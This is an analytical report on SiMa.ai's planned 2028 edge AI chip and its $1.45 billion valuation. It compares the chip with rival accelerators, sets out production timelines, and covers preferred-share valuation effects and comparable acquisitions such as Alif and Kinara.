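From the AGX Orin to Thor, Nvidia's dense 8-bit peak rose 3.75-fold and its peak per watt 1.7-fold. As a rough projection, the same gains again would produce a module with about 1,900 TOPS and 7 TOPS per watt. SiMa.ai's chip would have half that module's peak but more than twice its rated efficiency. SiMa.ai's case for 2028 is therefore much safer if it rests on power efficiency rather than "double Thor", a claim that could be outdated within months of the chip's release.

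### Axelera, Hailo and Qualcomm

The efficiency target looks less unusual when compared with other startups' chips. The next table uses specifications that Baltieri and Peruzzi collected at Covision Lab in 2026. It shows dense INT8 figures where the manufacturer gives them.

| Chip | INT8 TOPS | Power | TOPS per watt | External memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SiMa.ai's next chip | 1,000 (target) | 60 W (reported) | 16.7 | not announced |
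| Axelera Europa | 629 | 45 W | 14.0 | 200 GB/s |
| Axelera Metis | 214 | 8–15 W | 15 (company's figure) | 4–16 GB |
| Hailo-8 | 26 | 2.5 W | 10.4 | none |
| Hailo-10H | 20 | under 3.5 W | at least 5.7 | 8 GB |
| Qualcomm IQ-9075 | 50 or 100 | depends on system | not given | up to 36 GB |

Axelera's Europa is the closest match to SiMa.ai's planned chip. Its rated efficiency is only 16 percent below SiMa.ai's target, and it was already in early access when Baltieri and Peruzzi wrote, at least a year before SiMa.ai's chip is due. The rated efficiency of Metis, Axelera's current chip, is also close to the target. SiMa.ai's target is therefore plausible for 2028, but its chip will face competition.

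The comparison is slightly unfair to SiMa.ai, because Europa is only an accelerator, and a robot maker has to add the cost and power draw of a separate host computer. SiMa.ai's SoCs include Arm cores and camera connections, which could easily make up for a 16 percent difference. Europa also has less memory bandwidth than Thor. Metis couldn't run several of Covision Lab's twelve test models, and Europa uses the same Voyager software. Unless Axelera has improved that software, some customers won't be able to run their models on Europa.

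Hailo's chips, at the other end of the range, compete with Modalix rather than its successor. The Hailo-8 typically draws 2.5 watts and keeps everything in on-chip memory. Hailo therefore doesn't have to buy DRAM for it, an advantage while memory prices are high, but the on-chip memory is too small for a large language model. The Hailo-10H adds 8 GB of memory to run one. Its advertised 40 TOPS is a 4-bit figure, so its 8-bit peak is 20 TOPS, less than half of Modalix's. A Hailo-8 would probably suit a battery-powered camera that only has to detect people better than Modalix would, provided the camera already has a processor to run the rest of its software.

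Qualcomm's Dragonwing IQ-9075 is a full SoC like Modalix and comes in versions with 50 and 100 dense TOPS. It ran all twelve of Covision Lab's models. Its memory interface has six 16-bit channels, which at 6,400 megabits per second per line gives about 77 GB/s, a quarter less than Modalix. The faster version has twice Modalix's peak TOPS, but the lower memory bandwidth puts a lower limit on its text generation speed. Baltieri and Peruzzi don't give a power figure because power use depends on the rest of the system, so their work doesn't show which chip is more efficient.

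Qualcomm also commits to supplying the IQ-9075 for more than ten years and specifies it for chip temperatures from −40 to 115 °C, advantages that TOPS figures don't measure. A factory may use a machine for longer than SiMa.ai has existed, and the machine's manufacturer has to be able to buy replacement parts. For that manufacturer, halving the chip's power draw may not be worth the risk of depending on a startup.

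These efficiency figures are also only roughly comparable because the companies measure power differently. Hailo quotes its chip's typical power, Axelera quotes the heat that Europa's cooling must handle, and Nvidia's 130 watts is the maximum for a module that includes 128 GB of memory. Thor's 4 TOPS per watt would be higher if Nvidia counted only the accelerator's power, though probably not four times higher.

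### The car market

SiMa.ai also wants the new hardware used in driver assistance systems and car cockpits, where Nvidia sells a version of Thor called DRIVE AGX Thor. Nvidia lists that chip at up to 1,000 INT8 TOPS, the same number as SiMa.ai's target. Nvidia's number is probably a sparse figure, because it is so close to the Jetson version's sparse INT8 peak of 1,035. If so, the chip's dense peak is about 500 TOPS, and SiMa.ai's chip would again have twice as much.

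Some carmakers, including Tesla, design their own chips of this kind instead of buying them. Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding* puts the gain from Tesla's planned SI6 at 80 times more computing performance. That figure can't be compared with SiMa.ai's target without knowing the starting point, the number format and the power. Tesla's approach suggests that the largest customers may want to control their own designs. SiMa.ai could still reach some of them by licensing its accelerator or selling chiplets.

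Even if the 2028 chip is ready on time, drones and robots will probably use it well before cars do. Carmakers choose a model's main computer years before the model goes on sale, and they require extra reliability and safety testing.

### From a finished design to volume production

"In the first half of 2028" could refer to any of several stages, which are many months apart. Engineers first finish the design and send it to the manufacturer, a step called tape-out. The manufacturer makes the masks used to project the circuit patterns onto silicon, then builds the chip layer by layer over several months. The designers then test the first chips. A serious mistake can require new masks and add several more months.

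If the chips work, the company sends samples to customers, who start building products and software around them. Meanwhile, it qualifies the chip, which means testing many copies for early failures. One common test runs them at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Volume production starts once the chip has passed and the factory can make enough working copies at an acceptable cost.

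Modalix, SiMa.ai's second-generation chip, shows how long the company takes to complete the later stages of bringing a chip to market. In April 2024, SiMa.ai promised the chip "for release in Q1 of 2025" in *SiMa.ai Secures Funds and Readies New Generative Edge AI Platform*. It announced Modalix that September and began shipping samples in January 2025. Production started in August 2025, according to *SiMa.ai Next-Gen Platform for Physical AI in Production*. SiMa.ai kept its promise if "release" meant samples, but was more than four months late if it meant a chip that customers could order in quantity.

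The same seven months between samples and production would have a large effect on the new chip:

| Meaning of "first half of 2028" | Samples | Volume production |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | January–June 2028 | August 2028–January 2029 |
| Volume production | June–November 2027 | January–June 2028 |

To start production in the first half of 2028, SiMa.ai would probably have to tape out the chip in the first half of 2027, within nine months of announcing its funding. That is possible if the design was well advanced by September 2026. The first-generation chip took longer. SiMa.ai had finished its architecture by May 2020 and shipped it 27 months later, in August 2022. The company was new then and should be faster now, but even a delay half that long would matter against a competitor with new modules coming in 2027.

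Modalix is also an easier test than the 2028 chip, because it kept its predecessor's peak of 50 TOPS. The 2028 chip needs 20 times that, so SiMa.ai has to redesign or greatly enlarge the accelerator and find a way to supply it with data.

SiMa.ai has fallen short of its plans before. In its 2024 brief for Modalix, it promised versions from 25 to 200 TOPS, but none of its later briefs goes above 50. It may have replaced the larger versions with its offer to combine up to four Modalix chips, for a total of up to 200 TOPS, or it may have decided that too few customers wanted them. The largest single chip it has shipped is a quarter as fast as the 200-TOPS version it planned in 2024, and it now intends to build a chip five times as fast as that version. Samples in customers' hands by the end of 2027 would be a good sign that production in the first half of 2028 is realistic.

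## What the $1.45 billion valuation means and what would justify it

Investors paid $150 million for new shares in SiMa.ai, and the $1.45 billion valuation is calculated as if every other share in the company were worth as much as theirs. This probably overstates the company's value by 15 to 30 percent. Revenue is a bigger uncertainty, because SiMa.ai hasn't disclosed a figure to compare with the valuation.

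### Before or after the new money

A pre-money valuation is the value a company and its investors agree on before the new cash arrives, and a post-money valuation includes that cash. The difference affects how much of SiMa.ai the investors bought and how much its value has risen since 2025, when PitchBook put it at $960 million.

| | If $1.45 billion is post-money | If $1.45 billion is pre-money |
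|---|---|---|
| Value before the round | $1.30 billion | $1.45 billion |
| Value after the round | $1.45 billion | $1.60 billion |
| Share of the company sold | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| Rise from $960 million | 35% | 51% |

These increases assume that PitchBook's figure was post-money. When The Information reported a premium of more than 45 percent during the negotiations, it compared the expected $1.4 billion directly with the $960 million. If both figures are post-money, part of that premium is the new investors' cash.

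Forge's *SiMa.ai IPO*, a page from a marketplace for shares in private companies, lists the $1.45 billion as post-money. Forge estimates valuations from certificates of incorporation, the legal documents that set out the terms of each class of shares. It also gives the price per share in several rounds:

| Round | Price per share | Forge's post-money valuation |
|---|---|---|
| Series A, May 2020 | $1.38 | $86 million |
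| Series B, May 2021 | $5.13 | $434 million |
| Series B-1, August 2025 | $7.09 | $1.08 billion |
| Series C, September 2026 | $9.18 | $1.45 billion |

At $9.18 a share, the $1.45 billion valuation corresponds to about 158 million shares. If that total includes the 16 million new shares sold in this round, SiMa.ai had about 142 million before it. PitchBook's $960 million valuation, at the 2025 share price, corresponds to about 135 million shares after that year's round. The share count would then have grown by about 5 percent in the year between the rounds, which stock for employees and Micron's investment could explain.

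Forge's own 2025 estimate fits the pre-money reading better. A valuation of $1.08 billion implies 152 million shares, so under the post-money reading, SiMa.ai's share count would have had to fall by 10 million before the Series C. Post-money is still the better guess because the venture capital industry normally quotes valuations that way, but at least one of the published figures is probably wrong.

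SiMa.ai's progress also looks more modest when measured by share price. Forge's valuation of the company more than tripled between May 2021 and September 2026, but the share price rose only 79 percent, or about 11 percent a year. The rest of the increase came from issuing more shares. From 2025 to 2026, the share price rose 29 percent, less than either figure for the company as a whole.

### Why the headline overstates the company's value

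Venture investors usually buy preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. Founders and employees mostly hold ordinary shares or options to buy them.

According to Forge, SiMa.ai's preferred shares have fairly standard terms. If another company buys SiMa.ai, each investor can either take back its original investment or convert to ordinary shares and receive a proportional part of the price. All the preferred shares that Forge lists rank equally, so the newest investors don't get paid ahead of earlier ones.

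If SiMa.ai sold for $700 million, the Series C investors' stake of about 10.3 percent would be worth $72 million as ordinary shares. They would take their $150 million back instead, leaving less for the other shareholders. A $400 million sale wouldn't cover the roughly $500 million that investors have put in. Assuming all the rounds have the same terms, the preferred shareholders would split the whole amount and the ordinary shareholders would get nothing.

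A preferred share is therefore worth more than an ordinary one, but the post-money formula prices them the same. To measure how much difference this makes, Gornall and Strebulaev (2017), in *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, modeled the prices at which a company might be sold or go public and calculated what each class of shares would receive in each case. They then found the company value at which the newest shares were worth exactly what investors had paid for them.

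Their basic example resembles SiMa.ai's round. A company raises $100 million at a post-money valuation of $1 billion, and its investors have the right to their money back, with no extra terms. Under the model, the company's fair value is $771 million, so the headline valuation overstates the company's value by 30 percent and the value of an ordinary share by 28 percent.

Part of the gap comes from unissued stock options, which companies set aside for future employees. The post-money formula includes them as if somebody already owned them. Without them, the overstatement in the example falls to 23 percent.

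If the valuation were overstated by the full 30 percent, SiMa.ai would be worth about $1.1 billion. The overstatement is probably smaller, because SiMa.ai's earlier investors hold far more preferred stock than those in the example. The new investors would have to share any shortfall with them, which makes the new shares' protection less valuable. If the overstatement were 15 percent, the company would be worth about $1.26 billion.

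Real valuations often overstate fair value by more. Gornall and Strebulaev (2020) studied 135 American companies with reported valuations above $1 billion and found that those valuations averaged 48 percent above fair value. Many of the companies had given their latest investors extra protection. The payments company Square, for example, promised investors who paid $15.46 a share in 2014 at least $18.56 a share if it went public. It went public a year later at $9 and had to give them $93 million worth of extra shares.

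Generous terms can even hide a fall in a company's value. SpaceX raised its valuation by 36 percent in 2008 after promising new investors twice their money back, but its fair value fell by 67 percent, according to the model. Forge lists the same basic terms for SiMa.ai's 2025 and 2026 rounds, so more generous terms don't appear to explain its higher valuation. But Gornall and Strebulaev found that commercial databases miss some protections, including guarantees like Square's, and Forge's page has no entry for those.

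The model also assumes that the new investors paid a fair price for their shares. It corrects for the terms of the deal, but it can't be used to judge whether $9.18 was a sensible price, because that depends on how much SiMa.ai can sell.

Later valuations from mutual funds such as Fidelity's may not help much either. Gornall and Strebulaev found that most such funds raise all their shares in a company to the price of its latest round, regardless of the terms of each share class.

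### What quadrupled

Dina reports that SiMa.ai claimed its "revenue growth quadrupled" between 2024 and 2025 but gave no revenue figures. Koetsier wrote in one summary that revenue "is projected to quadruple" over the same period, even though 2025 had ended nine months earlier. Koetsier's second summary describes revenue as quadrupling, without calling this a projection. Evertiq's account of the press release doesn't mention revenue.

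Revenue and revenue growth are very different things to quadruple. Suppose a company had sales of $4 million in 2023 and $5 million in 2024, which is growth of 25 percent. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the wording matters:

| What quadrupled | Sales in 2025 | $1.45 billion as a multiple of sales |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $20 million | 73 |
| The growth rate, from 25 to 100 percent | $10 million | 145 |
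| The added revenue, from $1 million to $4 million | $9 million | 161 |

Quadrupled growth can be a stronger claim than quadrupled revenue. If sales had doubled in 2024, quadrupling that 100 percent growth rate would mean 400 percent growth, bringing sales to $25 million. SiMa.ai most likely means that revenue quadrupled, since people often use "revenue growth" loosely and Koetsier's second version matches that reading.

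Even then, the claim is hard to interpret without a starting figure. It could describe a company whose revenue grew from $1 million to $4 million or one whose revenue grew from $20 million to $80 million. At $1.45 billion, the first would be valued at more than 360 times its sales and the second at about 18 times. Private companies often keep their revenue secret, so SiMa.ai's silence doesn't prove that its revenue is small.

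Measuring growth in 2025 also favors SiMa.ai, because it had only its first-generation chip on general sale in 2024 and production of Modalix began in August 2025. Early orders for a new chip often include development kits and stock for distributors. A thousand kits at the 2025 price would bring in $1.5 million, enough to sharply raise the growth rate of a company with very low sales. Revenue for 2026 would be much better evidence, because by then customers who liked the kits should have started to order modules in quantity.

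### How many modules would support the price

Fast-growing chip companies can trade at high multiples of their sales. At an illustrative multiple of ten, SiMa.ai would need annual sales of $145 million to support its $1.45 billion valuation. That is about 415,000 of its cheapest modules, at $349 each, or about 242,000 of the $599 version.

That only justifies the price already paid. Investors in a risky startup expect much more than to break even. For them to triple their money, SiMa.ai would have to be worth $4.35 billion, which at the same multiple means sales of $435 million a year, or about 1.25 million of the cheapest modules. Selling new shares in the meantime would raise the required valuation. If later investors ended up with a fifth of the company, it would have to be worth about $5.4 billion for the Series C investors to triple their money.

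The chip planned for 2028 could make these targets easier to reach, because a much faster chip should sell for more. At a hypothetical price of $1,000, SiMa.ai would need to sell 145,000 a year to reach $145 million in revenue. The company could also earn revenue by licensing its accelerator design.

### The $50 trillion market and the 145 million devices

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, expects companies to ship a total of 145 million physical AI devices from 2025 to 2035. If SiMa.ai had no competitors and every device contained one of its $349 Modalix modules, it would take in about $51 billion over the period, an average of $4.6 billion a year. Rangasayee's "$50 trillion market" is roughly a thousand times the $51 billion, but it can't be used in this calculation because it isn't an estimate of chip sales.

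The forecast averages about 13 million devices a year, so 415,000 modules would be about 3 percent of that. This seems achievable for a good product. But shipments will probably be below average in the early years, when SiMa.ai most needs the sales, and Nvidia and Qualcomm already compete for them.

The forecast also leaves out some of SiMa.ai's best markets. Counterpoint Research counts only vehicles at level 4 and above, which can drive themselves, at least in some areas, without a human ready to take over. SiMa.ai is targeting driver assistance, which is mostly found in ordinary cars below that level. The drone figures exclude consumer and defense models. Counterpoint Research's *Global Physical AI Device Market Tracker 2025* (2026) also covers high-end surveillance cameras, but the announcement of the 145 million mentions only vehicles, robots and drones.

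Ordinary cars could matter most. The world makes roughly 90 million motor vehicles a year, so putting one chip in 1 percent of them would require about 900,000 chips, more than twice the 415,000 in the example.

Humanoid robots, which get more attention, won't support the valuation any time soon. Counterpoint Research projects just over 100,000 installed by 2028. One $349 Modalix module for each would cost about $35 million in total. A humanoid would need a more powerful computer than that, but even at a hypothetical $2,000 each, the total would be only about $200 million, spread over several years and all suppliers. Koetsier reports that SiMa.ai expects humanoids to take off in 2028. If the company is right, most of the revenue would come after that.

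### Customers, suppliers and investors

Dina lists Bosch, Emerson, Micron, Synopsys and TRUMPF as "customers and partners", which doesn't show which of them pay SiMa.ai for chips, and SiMa.ai itself pays some of them.

Synopsys designed the vision processor cores inside Modalix, so it is a supplier. Micron is an investor, and its memory goes into SiMa.ai's modules. Koetsier also calls Micron a customer. Micron could be using SiMa.ai's chips to inspect its own products, for example, but neither report describes such a purchase.

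Bosch, which makes car parts and industrial equipment, and Emerson, which makes factory automation systems, are the most promising names. Koetsier calls both of them customers in each summary, and either could eventually buy chips in large numbers. But a big manufacturer can become a customer by buying a few development kits for research, and neither Koetsier nor Dina names a Bosch or Emerson product that contains a SiMa.ai chip. TRUMPF, a German maker of industrial lasers and machine tools, appears only in Dina's combined list.

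The best-documented product is ARK Electronics' Modalix bundle, but it is a component for drone builders, and ARK's sales depend on them choosing Modalix for their own products. One named robot or camera in mass production would be stronger evidence of demand than the whole list of partners.

### Why orders take years to become revenue

A chip company gets a "design win" when a manufacturer chooses its chip for a future product. The manufacturer then has to design the circuit board, adapt its software and test prototypes. It may also need safety approval before it can start production. Until then, it buys only samples and development kits, and may pay a fee for engineering help.

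The process is especially slow for cars, which often go on sale three or four years after the carmaker chooses a main computer. Suppose a carmaker chose SiMa.ai's chip in 2028 and planned to buy 600,000 chips at $300 each over the life of the model. SiMa.ai could announce a win worth $180 million, but if production started in 2031 with 20,000 cars, its first year of sales would bring in $6 million.

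SiMa.ai has acknowledged this delay before. In 2024, its automotive head, Kroeger, said the company was talking to Indian carmakers about driver assistance but didn't expect revenue from those talks in the coming year, according to Outlook Business' *ML Firm SiMa.ai To Expand Talent Pool With $70 Million Funding*.

Factories often adopt new chips faster than carmakers do, but they are cautious too. A manufacturer might test a new inspection camera on one production line for several months before installing it on fifty, because stopping a line over a faulty camera could cost far more than the cheaper chip saves. Customers who have gone through this testing rarely want to repeat it, so a successful product can bring SiMa.ai orders for many years.

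The delay may not suit SiMa.ai's investors. Gornall and Strebulaev assume an average of four years between a funding round and a sale or stock market listing, which for the Series C would mean 2030. Most car revenue from the 2028 chip would arrive after that. Sales of Modalix for drones, cameras and industrial machines would therefore have to justify much of the price, or a buyer would have to pay for orders that hadn't yet turned into revenue.

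### What buyers paid for other edge AI companies

One such purchase came less than three weeks before SiMa.ai's announcement. On 9 September, Analog Devices, a large maker of sensor and power chips, agreed to buy Alif Semiconductor for $1.35 billion in cash (Analog Devices, 2026). Alif could receive up to $200 million more under certain conditions, according to Evertiq's *Analog Devices to acquire AI processor company Alif Semiconductor for $1.35B* (2026). The companies had completed the deal by mid-November (Evertiq, *Analog Devices completes acquisition of Alif Semiconductor*, 2026).

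Alif's sale for $1.35 billion in cash helps SiMa.ai's case because Alif is also a young Silicon Valley company that designs chips for running AI on devices. Alif's buyer paid for the whole company, so that price is firmer than SiMa.ai's $1.45 billion valuation, which investors set by buying about a tenth of the company. After the correction for preferred shares, SiMa.ai's value would be slightly below Alif's price.

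But the two companies sell very different products. Alif makes microcontrollers, small chips for devices such as wearables and sensors. Kleiner Perkins, an Alif investor, cites a company test in which an Alif chip ran a small language model on 36 milliwatts. SiMa.ai advertises Modalix at under 10 watts, which could be more than 250 times as much. Alif's possible market includes huge numbers of cheap devices that could never power a Modalix.

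Alif's chips were also already shipping in production to consumer and industrial customers. Analog Devices could afford to pay more than a financial investor because it can sell Alif's chips alongside its own to its existing customers. A similar buyer might see the same opportunity in SiMa.ai, but a funding round doesn't show that such a buyer exists.

Alif reached a similar valuation with much less money. Electronic Design's *Analog Devices to Buy Edge Processor Startup for $1.35 Billion* puts its funding at more than $70 million, against SiMa.ai's $500 million. SiMa.ai's investors therefore need a much higher sale price to earn the same return. The difference in funding doesn't make SiMa.ai's technology worth less, since bigger chips cost more to develop.

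Hailo and Axelera make chips closer to SiMa.ai's, but the valuations from their funding rounds have the same weakness as SiMa.ai's. Each valuation multiplies the price of the newest preferred shares by the total number of shares, and each reflects the same investor enthusiasm for edge AI.

NXP's purchase of Kinara avoids that problem and involves a more similar product. NXP, a Dutch chipmaker with many car and industrial customers, agreed in February 2025 to pay $307 million in cash for Kinara, which makes low-power accelerators that can run generative AI on a device. SiMa.ai should be worth more, because Modalix is a complete SoC while Kinara's accelerators need a separate host processor, and interest in physical AI has grown since then. But without revenue figures, a valuation almost five times Kinara's price is hard to justify. If SiMa.ai sold for what Kinara did, its investors would get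 back about 60 cents for each dollar they put in, and employees with ordinary shares would get nothing.
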